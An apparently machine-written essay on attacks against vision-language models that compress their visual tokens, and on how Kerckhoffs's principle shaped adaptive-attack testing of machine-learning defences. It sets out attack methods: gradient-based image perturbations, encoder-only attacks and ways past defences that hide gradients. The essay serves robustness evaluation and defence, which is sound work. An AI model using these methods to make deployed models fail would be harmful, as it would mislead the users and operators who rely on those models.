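# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Secret Token Budgets in Vision-Language Models

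## Token compression, attacked images and the unknown budget

A large vision-language model is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. A user can send a photograph and a question, and the model answers in text. A separate network first cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector called a visual token. Each picture produces hundreds or thousands of these tokens. Most add little to the answer, but each takes computing time, so operators often use visual token compression, which drops or merges most of the tokens and passes only K of them to the language model. K is called the token budget.

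Changes to an image that are too faint for a person to notice can make vision-language models answer wrongly. Several attacks published in 2026 target models that compress their visual tokens, and the attackers tune them without knowing which compression method the model uses or how many tokens it keeps. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, by contrast, cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. It is therefore unclear what a test against a less informed attacker can establish about a compressed model's security.

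### One image, 576 tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model. It is old by now, but researchers still use it as a standard test bench for compression, and its numbers are easy to follow. The model takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions, divides the image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder gives each patch a vector, which makes 576 visual tokens.

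Each layer of the encoder mixes the vectors through attention. It compares every vector with every other, converts the comparisons into weights, and blends the vectors according to those weights. A token therefore represents its own patch only roughly, and a change to one corner of the image can alter tokens elsewhere. CLIP also has an extra vector, the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. Many compressors use the weights between the CLS token and the patches to measure each patch's importance.

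The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each of the encoder's vectors into a vector as long as those that represent words (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this step. The language model, Vicuna, receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence and writes its answer token by token.

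Most of that sequence is picture. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VisionZip*, the text amounts to somewhere between a few dozen and just over a hundred tokens, against 576 for the image. In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that cuts a larger image into several views, the image takes up 2,880. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to process n tokens as

T × (4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm)

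where T is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and m the inner width of a part of each layer called the feed-forward network. Papers on compression tend to stress the middle term, the cost of comparing every token with every other, because it grows with the square of n. At the size of LLaVA-1.5 it is actually a minor item. With d = 4,096 and about 676 tokens in all, it comes to roughly 8% of the first term alone, so most of what compression saves there is simply proportional to the number of tokens removed. For high-resolution images and long videos the square begins to matter.

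### Keeping K of them

Compression works because visual tokens receive very unequal attention. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* that the top 20% of visual tokens receive about 80% of the CLS token's attention. The simplest compressor ranks the tokens by this attention and keeps the top K.

Suppose an image has nine patches, numbered row by row, with attention scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08, 0.41, 0.22, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.03. With K = 3, the compressor keeps patches 5, 6 and 8 and discards the rest. With K = 2 it would keep only 5 and 6, and with K = 4 it would also keep patch 4. Somebody who has the scores but not K knows the order in which the compressor selects tokens, but not how many it keeps.

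The compression mechanism is the rule that scores the tokens and decides which to keep or merge, and K is one of its settings. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a mechanism by where in the model it acts, how it scores tokens and how many it retains (K). It is useful to treat K separately, because the first two are design choices that have usually been published, while an operator can change K at will. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that systems under varying load often adjust the retention rate (K as a share of all tokens) automatically, so the same image may be processed with many tokens at one moment and few at the next. This can lead to what they call compression-specific failures, in which the model answers an attacked image correctly with all its tokens but wrongly after compression, so an engineer who tests only the uncompressed model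 will not find them.

Mechanism and budget are not always separate. The original version of PruMerge, a compressor introduced in *LLaVA-PruMerge* (Shang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), has no preset K. It keeps the tokens whose CLS attention is a statistical outlier, exceeding the third quartile of the scores by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. In the nine-patch example, only patch 5 passes. The number kept depends on the image. A screen full of text gets more tokens than a billboard against a blue sky, and the average on LLaVA-1.5 is about 32. Anyone who knows the rule and the image can work out the budget of such a compressor. Later experiments often fix K to compare PruMerge with other compressors.

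In *Don't Ask the LLM*, Shin, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how several compressors affect LLaVA-1.5 in ordinary use, reporting performance across eight benchmarks as a share of the uncompressed model's. VisionZip retains 98.0% with 192 tokens and 94.2% with 64, a ninth of the original number. FastV retains 89.9% and 74.5% with the same token counts. An operator therefore has some freedom in choosing the budget K, but how much depends on the compression mechanism.

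### Six compressors

Six compressors recur in the literature on attacks. They differ in where they act and how they score tokens. Attention-based scoring measures how much weight a token receives from other tokens. Similarity-based scoring treats a token as redundant if it resembles others.

| Compressor | Where it acts | Scores by | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | before the language model | attention | merges them by similarity into a few extra tokens |
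| PruMerge | before the language model | attention | merges them by similarity into the kept tokens |
| VisPruner | before the language model | attention, then similarity | drops them |
| FlowCut | before the language model, over several encoder layers | attention and similarity, weighted by signal strength | drops them |
| DivPrune | before the language model | similarity | drops them |
| FastV | inside the language model | attention | drops them |

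VisionZip is close to the nine-patch example. It keeps the tokens with the most CLS attention, which Yang and colleagues call dominant tokens. It then picks an evenly spaced sample of the leftover tokens, assigns each of the rest to the sampled token it most resembles, and averages each group into one "contextual" token. This is meant to preserve small details that attracted little attention. PruMerge also merges leftover tokens, but into the tokens it has already selected.

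VisPruner, a compressor by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, fills part of its budget with the tokens that receive the most encoder attention. It then repeatedly removes the remaining tokens that are most similar to others, until those left fit the rest of the budget. This second step is needed because attention favours foreground objects, and a user may well ask about the background.

In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that some tokens receive a lot of attention from the CLS token but carry a weak signal and resemble it only slightly, so they don't rely on a single score from a single layer. FlowCut adds an attention score to a similarity score, multiplies the sum by a measure of the token's signal strength, and accumulates the result over layers. It removes tokens in stages until it reaches a target number, and removes more of them where attention is already concentrated.

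*DivPrune* (Alvar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does not use attention. It looks for the set of K tokens whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible, measured by the angle between their vectors. In practice, the algorithm starts with the token farthest from its nearest neighbour, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from everything chosen so far until it has K. As with plain top-K selection, a smaller budget yields the first part of the same list.

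FastV ranks visual tokens inside the language model, so its scores can't be computed from the vision encoder alone. The five other compressors work on what the encoder has already produced. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* that beyond the language model's second layer, image tokens receive on average only 0.21% of the attention that tokens of the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's question) receive. FastV keeps all visual tokens through the first layers, ranks them by the attention they have received there, and drops a fixed percentage. Dropping half of them after layer 2 removes about 45% of the operations in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. (Chen and colleagues use K for the layer at which FastV cuts, not for the token budget.)

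LLaVA-1.5 is an imperfect example because its encoder has a CLS token, and *ERASE* (2026) notes that many modern vision-language models use encoders without one. For such encoders, VisionZip and VisPruner average the attention that each token receives from all the others. Tokens can still be ranked this way, but results obtained with CLS attention may not carry over unchanged.

### Attacked images

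An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model fail. In an image, it raises or lowers each pixel value by a small amount, and the perturbation bound ε is the largest amount allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 2/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 2. Changes this small are hard to see, but the attacker can coordinate them across all 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 colour image.

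The usual way to find a good perturbation is projected gradient descent. The attacker first needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network has gone wrong, and then works in a loop:

1. Start from the clean image, usually with a little random noise added.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which indicates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
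4. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and return to step 2.

The fifth step is the "projection" in projected gradient descent, although the procedure is actually an ascent because the attacker wants to increase the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use ε = 2/255, steps of 0.5/255 and 100 rounds in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*. A pixel can therefore go from its original value to the bound in four steps, which leaves the remaining rounds for refining the pattern.

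The attacker could use the improbability of the correct answer as the loss, but would then have to know the question and compute gradients through the entire model, including the language model. An encoder-based attack takes less computation and uses no question, answer or language model. It pushes the encoder's output for the attacked image as far as possible from its output for the clean one, measured by the angle between the vectors. *VEAttack*, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues take as their baseline, works this way. The attacker hopes that a language model given distorted tokens will go wrong about whatever the user asks.

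Researchers measure the damage by robust accuracy, the share of questions the model still answers correctly on attacked images. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks. On VQA-v2, which asks everyday questions about photographs, uncompressed LLaVA gets 74.5% right on clean images and 55.8% under the baseline attack. With VisionZip and K = 64, the figures are 69.3% and 53.5%.

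Compression lowers accuracy even without an attack, so a robust accuracy means little without the clean accuracy at the same K. Accuracy also stays well above zero on some benchmarks when the model can't see the image. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave the language model no visual tokens, it still answered 44.3% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly by guessing from the wording. A robust accuracy in the mid-forties on that benchmark therefore means that the picture has become practically useless to the model. On TextVQA, where the answer usually has to be read off a sign or a label, accuracy without visual tokens is only 10.3%, which leaves much more room for an attack to lower accuracy.

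### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attacker, and the threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues follow earlier encoder-based attacks in choosing a gray-box setting. Their attacker has full access to the vision encoder, including its weights and gradients, but cannot see inside the compressor or the language model. They treat K as an unknown that is fixed only when the model runs, so their attack, CAGE, has to work without it.

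They argue that vision encoders are often open source, so an attacker can download one, while the language model is typically proprietary and compression is diverse in practice and often customised by the model's owner. They add that computing gradients through a whole substitute model takes a lot of computation, and the resulting perturbation tends to fit that one model too closely. *VEAttack* makes a similar case based on the attacker's effort. White-box attacks need the full model and labels for each task, so the work grows with every new task, while black-box attacks have to use a substitute model and usually need larger, more visible perturbations. Attacking the encoder is efficient because many models reuse the same one.

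Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The ones about effort explain why an attacker might prefer to work on the encoder alone, and they would hold even if the owner published everything else. The claim about encoders is solid, at least for models like LLaVA that use an off-the-shelf encoder, but the claim about compressors is weaker. All six compressors in the table come from published papers, most of which link to their code, so in many cases the attacker is probably missing only which of a few known rules is running and the value of K. An attacker who has the encoder can also compute the attention scores that VisionZip, VisPruner and PruMerge use for ranking. Only a compressor like FastV uses scores that this attacker can't compute, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues leave that kind out of their experiments.

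Zhang, Zhang and colleagues study two attackers. The first knows the model and every detail of its compression, which they describe as the worst case for assessing the security limits of compressed inference. The second knows neither and can send only a limited number of queries. The gray-box attacker, who has the encoder but not the token budget K, falls between them.

Suppose a compressed model keeps most of its accuracy under a gray-box attack by someone who does not know the token budget K. The tokens that survive compression may be hard to corrupt within the bound ε. Or the attacker may have used much of the perturbation on tokens that the compressor discarded, and would have succeeded if they had known K. The robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the model would resist an attacker who knows K.

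## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and why cryptographers hold it

Cryptographers avoid this ambiguity by applying Kerckhoffs's principle from the start. In its modern form, which Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and even the algorithm counts as public knowledge. People mostly quote the rule as a slogan, but the original texts are more specific about what may stay secret and why.

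### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In January 1883 a French military journal printed the first part of his survey of ciphers. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, is not concerned with ciphers for a brief exchange between a few people, for which he thinks many ingenious tricks will do. He wants a system that the commanders of an army can share for an unlimited time, although they cannot change their arrangements at a moment's notice and should carry nothing that would help an enemy read their messages. He sets six requirements for it:

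1. In practice, if not in mathematical theory, the enemy must be unable to decipher it.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
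6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs writes that everyone accepted the last three requirements but not the others. Some experts argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes longer to break is good enough, especially if the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. Kerckhoffs disagreed because a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for longer, and an enemy who has broken one message can at once read every later one in the same key. He calls the freedom to change keys essential but also "a deceptive advantage", which nobody should count on during a long campaign.

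Later writers took the second requirement as "Kerckhoffs's principle". By secrecy, Kerckhoffs means secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices, and he explicitly excludes the key. If too many people hold these materials, the enemy may capture them in any battle, so an army that relies on a secret system can give it only to its top commanders. For this reason he rejects the code dictionary that the French army was using, as well as a cipher based on a metal plate with holes in it, although the cipher seemed indecipherable to him.

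Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget the clause about changing the key. That clause belongs with the second requirement because, if the enemy can have everything but the key, the correspondents need to be able to replace their only remaining secret.

The mathematician Claude Shannon put the rule into mathematical form in 1949. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, …, Tₘ, each of which turns messages into cryptograms. The key determines which transformation the sender uses, and each key i has a probability pᵢ. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key the sender has chosen.

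One might object that a real codebreaker often doesn't know the system. Shannon replies that the codebreaker can then treat the unknown system as part of the key. Suppose a cryptogram may come from any of three types of cipher. The choice of type becomes the first part of the key, and the codebreaker assigns each type a probability. Shannon's measure for the size of a key space shows how little this may add:

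H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Three equally likely types add log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the codebreaker is 80% sure of one type and considers the other two equally likely, the three add only about 0.9 bits, slightly less than one more random bit in the key would add.

Shannon's other reply is that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thinks it is realistic in the long run, because the designer of even an entirely new system must expect the enemy to eventually discover how it works.

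In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems and called it open design. They wrote that protection should depend on potential attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on their ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

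### Why cryptographers accept the rule

Kerckhoffs's main argument is that designs leak. He mentions that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. Everyone who builds or operates a system needs some access to its design, and each copy gives the enemy another chance to steal it. If the device is mass-produced, the enemy can simply buy one.

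A leaked design is also much harder to replace than a leaked key. Choosing a new key is enough to protect later messages. To replace a secret design, experts have to invent and test a new one, which then has to be installed on every device. Devices that communicate with each other may all have to switch at the same time.

People are also poor judges of the systems they rely on. Kerckhoffs tells of an enciphered dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, an officer, to try without it, and his son solved it within hours. Outsiders who can study a design may find such weaknesses before an enemy does.

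Security experts widely accept this argument, but Park and Park (2026) observe in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that the consensus rested on experience rather than on theory or data. They offer a game-theoretic model in which "good" hackers report the flaws they find and "bad" hackers exploit them. Both choose which system to examine, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones.

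Some invented numbers show how the model works. Two equally skilled hackers, one good and one bad, each choose to examine either an open system or a closed one. If they choose the same system, each has an even chance of finding its flaw first. Finding a flaw is worth 1 to the good hacker and 10 to the bad one, and examining the closed system subtracts 2 from either hacker's payoff. The good hacker will always choose the open system, because examining the closed one would leave them with a loss. The bad hacker can expect 5 from competing on the open system, or 8 from examining the closed one alone. So the bad hacker finds the closed system's flaw first, and nobody repairs it in time.

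Park and Park prove that closed systems also do worse in more general versions of the model, with many hackers of varying skill and motivation. The result depends on bad hackers tending to gain more than good ones, and on at least some good hackers being able to examine open systems at no cost. It does not directly extend to cases where everyone faces a small cost to do so. I would therefore treat it as a plausible mechanism by which openness helps, not as a measurement of how much it helps.

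The last argument is that designers can measure how much protection a secret key gives. In Shannon's theory, a system's secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender could have used, so a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. If a key consists of n random bits, an attacker who tries every key needs up to 2ⁿ attempts, and a designer can publish that figure and revise it as computers get faster. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a secret design, because nobody can list the designs an attacker would consider or say how likely each one is. Attackers also usually learn a design by buying a device and taking it apart rather than by guessing.

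The number of keys is only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) keys, over 300 times as many as an 80-bit key allows. Yet a patient amateur can break it by counting letters. A designer can calculate from the key size how long it would take to try every key, but people have to scrutinize the cipher to find out whether there are faster attacks.

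### TEA1, a secret cipher that failed

TETRA is a European radio standard for police forces, armies, and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s. ETSI published most of the specification but showed the encryption algorithms only to manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement. According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, the four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, date from the mid-1990s and nominally use 80-bit keys. ETSI approved TEA1 for general use worldwide and TEA2 for European emergency services.

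In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they recovered three of the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and its software. A flaw in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on its main processor. They could then take over a second processor because Motorola had not configured the barrier between the two. The ciphers ran in a protected area of the second processor, and the software files contained them only in encrypted form, using AES, a strong public cipher, with a 128-bit key. Without breaking AES itself, the researchers worked out the key by removing parts of a lookup table from the processor's fast memory and measuring how long decryption took with different inputs.

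Once they could read TEA1, its weakness was obvious. The cipher compresses the 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so an attacker needs to try only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. One graphics card tried them all in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take some 460 million years. TETRA repeats some messages for reliability, and the attacker can recognise the right key because only that key decrypts all the copies to the same text.

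ETSI learned of the findings in early 2022, and the public learned of them on 24 July 2023. According to Crypto Museum, ETSI said that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s, and the researchers then ran their attack on a laptop from 1998. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, confirmed the 32-bit figure and said that export controls would not have allowed a full-strength key. Asked why ETSI had not told users, he answered that the algorithms were private. So TEA1 did depend on a secret design, because anyone who knew how it worked could ignore 48 of the key's 80 bits.

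It is unclear how long the secret lasted. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) points to a leaked diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption in TETRA radios for export to Iran as "less than 40-bits". After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers in Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had noticed the same weakness but did not intend to publish it.

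TEA1 cannot be repaired in a way that is compatible with existing equipment. To change ciphers, an operator has to update or replace every device on the network, with no secure transition period. Changing keys is easier, because TETRA networks can distribute new ones by radio, and they should in any case change keys at least every 23 days or so.

TEA2 makes a useful comparison. It had been just as secret as TEA1 and came to light in the same project, but the researchers found no serious weakness in the cipher. They even recommended that TEA1 users move to it. TEA2 had fallen into strangers' hands without causing much trouble, as Kerckhoffs required. (TETRA networks had other problems, one of which let attackers recover traffic regardless of the cipher.)

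The case only partly supports the argument from outside scrutiny. Murgatroyd objected that, apart from the short key, the flaws lay in the protocol and not in the secret algorithms. He has a point about the flaw that affected every cipher. Anybody could have found it in the public specification, but apparently nobody reported it for over two decades, so publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed nature of TETRA put researchers off. Murgatroyd's objection is less convincing for two other flaws. The weak scheme for hiding radios' identities was itself a secret algorithm, and the researchers could see a flaw in authentication only after they learned how simple one of the secret functions was.

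### Three different claims

"Security through obscurity" means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. People who reject it may have any of these claims in mind:

- Security must not depend on a secret design.
- Designers should publish their designs.
- Keeping a design secret adds nothing to security.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that a system's security not depend on keeping its design secret. The cipher TEA2 meets this requirement even though its owner keeps the design secret. Governments still keep many of their ciphers for classified messages secret, which doesn't violate the principle if those ciphers would remain secure if published.

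Cryptographers advise publishing a design mainly as a way to find out whether it would survive exposure. Kerckhoffs also advised openness, and wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy. This advice goes beyond his second requirement, which is only that a system must tolerate exposure.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that secrecy adds nothing. They noted that some people with a military background accepted that a mechanism must not rely on attackers' ignorance but still wanted to hide its design, because a hidden design may make an attack harder and, in particular, make the defenders more likely to notice it.

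### The case for secrecy

The law professor Peter Swire asked in 2004 why computer security experts favour disclosure when military experts favour secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer. Disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and help defenders by showing them what to fix. In a typical military setting, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, since an army can inform its own side privately and order it to improve its defences. With open-source software, disclosure helps defenders much more than attackers, who learn little they could not have found anyway. Outside programmers improve the code, and scattered users learn that they need to update.

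How well secrecy works depends heavily on how often the attacker can try. A hidden trap may well work against the first attack on a base, but it works less well if attackers can probe the defences with little effort, learn from each attempt and return. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire's model uses a variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attack, although the model ranks its variables only as high or low. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list complained that Swire's paper never defines when secrecy counts as "effective".

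Swire's argument counts against a general duty to publish and against the claim that secrecy adds nothing. It does little to weaken Kerckhoffs's principle, because Swire lists encryption algorithms among the things attackers can probe repeatedly. He also agrees that nobody should disclose keys, passwords or the combination of a safe.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, challenges the principle. Shannon imagined an attacker with unlimited computing power. Since the work of Diffie and Hellman in the 1970s, cryptographers have assumed that attackers can do only a feasible amount of computation. But they still assume that the attacker will find any feasible attack that exists, which makes the attacker, in Pavlovic's phrase, "an omnipotent programmer". Real attackers have limited ingenuity, so he thinks a defender might gain security from a system whose workings are hard to figure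 out, and from studying the attacker and adapting.

This criticism of the usual model is fair, but Pavlovic proposes a research programme, not a working defence. He wants "one-way programming", in which a program is easy to construct but an attack on it is hard to work out, and says this would be a powerful tool if anyone achieved it. Without something like it, a designer cannot say how much security the attacker's limited ingenuity provides. One-way programming would not have saved TEA1 either, because the difficult part there was extracting the cipher, and the attack that followed was a plain search.

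A more modest defence is that secrecy can add an extra layer of security and delay attackers. theochem.ru.nl's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which held up British codebreakers because they did not know the fixed wiring between the keyboard and the rotors. Murgatroyd likewise called obscurity "also a way of maintaining security".

Some evidence on whether secrecy delays attacks comes from the disclosure of software flaws rather than of designs. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when the discoverer of a flaw announced it to everyone at once than when the discoverer limited disclosure. A London School of Economics article on the same question, drawing on 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms, reports that full disclosure made attacks start and end sooner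 but left their total number about the same. Secrecy had some value in these cases because it delayed attacks, but defenders benefit only if they use the time to repair the flaw, and the owner of a secret design may not know when attackers have learned it.

### What makes a secret a key

Every system keeps something secret, so Kerckhoffs's principle would rule nothing out if a system's owner could call any secret the key. The arguments above suggest five properties that a secret needs before a system's security can depend on it.

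- It is random. Shannon's enemy knows how likely each key is, so a predictable key is worth less than its length suggests. The Motorola radio derived its random numbers only from a clock counter. Meijer and colleagues showed that an attacker who poses as the network and predicts such a number can make the radio accept a session key consisting entirely of zeros.

- It is large. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 passwords of four letters. This may be enough if an attacker has to type each one at a terminal, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, but a computer that tests a million per second needs less than half a second. (The token budget of LLaVA-1.5 can take at most 576 values.)

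- Its owner can replace it at low cost. A stolen key then exposes only the messages sent with it. Kerckhoffs's warning still applies, since being able to change a key is no help to someone who doesn't know that the enemy has it.

- It is independent of the rest of the design. Learning how the system works should not tell an attacker anything about which key is in use. A code dictionary fails this test because it is both the method and the secret, and a captured copy gives away both.

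- It is useless to an attacker who has only nearly guessed it. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit produces the same gibberish as any other wrong key, so the attacker cannot tell that the guess was close. If an attacker could check each bit separately, an 80-bit key would take at most 80 attempts instead of 2⁸⁰. Substitution ciphers fail for this reason despite their enormous number of keys. As Kerckhoffs demonstrates, a codebreaker who has identified the symbol for E can use it to find the next letter, and then the one after that, until the whole message is readable.

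## How the principle carried over to testing machine-learning defences

Machine-learning researchers came to assume a well-informed attacker because defences they had tested against less informed ones kept failing. Most of these failures involved image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers proposed many ways to keep a classifier's answers correct on attacked images, but often tested them only against standard attacks rather than adaptive ones, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

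### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences whose inventors claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. All nine came from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one whose inventors claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, wrong or useless, so projected gradient descent could not follow it to the harmful perturbations, which still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely, and their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, worked 45% of the time. They kept to the perturbation bound that each defence's inventors had set.

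One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. The inventors wrote their own attack for this encoding and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with ε at about 8/255. The classifier kept 50% accuracy, or 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images with the correct labels. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the classifier weaker. Other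 defences needed other workarounds, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws when the defence was random.

In the inventors' own tests, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while attacked images computed on a different model, without the encoding, lowered it to 67%. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the white-box attack should have done at least as well. When a white-box attack does worse, the attack itself is probably flawed.

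Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at the same bound, and the other kept 15% at half that bound.

Athalye and colleagues concluded from this that a defender may keep the model's weights secret, but a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. It should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They also recommended choosing the best attack separately for each image. If one attack fools a model on half the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone reduces accuracy to 50%, but together they reduce it to 0%.

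### Kerckhoffs enters the guidelines

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned such lessons into guidelines and cited Kerckhoffs by name. It says testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because nobody can reasonably expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access to the model.

They do allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but the defender has to justify it. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. For example, if a defender adds the same secret random vector to every output of a classifier, an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The system may also draw new random numbers for each input, as long as the attacker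 knows their distribution.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that. They regret not making this clear and ask others not to cite that work to support such testing.

One reason to test with strong attacks is that they help to estimate how badly a system could fail by accident. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who deliberately searches for it may succeed. When estimating accidental failures, it does not matter whether any real attacker would know as much as the tester.

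By 2020 almost everyone who proposed a defence tried adaptive attacks, but many of these attacks were poor. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, resembles token compression in form. In every layer of the network, it keeps the largest activations (a tenth of them in the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested) and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the image alter which activations are kept, which makes the loss jump. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps and noticed that it succeeded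 only by chance. When they plotted the loss, they saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, so the gradient at any one point was misleading. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. After 100 steps with these averages, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, but no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A tester who knows everything about a defence still has to work out how to use that knowledge. The researchers are also sceptical of transfer attacks, which are computed on a substitute model and then tried on the real one. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of less than about 50% robustness.

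### The norm in 2025 and 2026

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines on adaptive attacks with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) now also tells developers to evaluate mitigations against strong adaptive attacks, and it includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks. NIST admits that white-box attacks involve very strong assumptions, and it calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. It uses the white-box attacker mainly to test the worst case.

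In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues applied the same standard to defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and again found that adaptive attacks overcame defences that had looked strong. In 2026 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assumed a fully informed attacker in their work on compressed vision-language models. Other researchers still object to the norm, partly because they think a classifier is not much like a cipher.

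### Ciphers and classifiers

Cryptographers can say exactly what it means to break a cipher. In one common test the attacker sees a ciphertext that encrypts one of two messages and has to say which. Pure guessing is right half the time. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs with ideas from cryptography, states the requirement as

P = 1/2 + ξ(λ)

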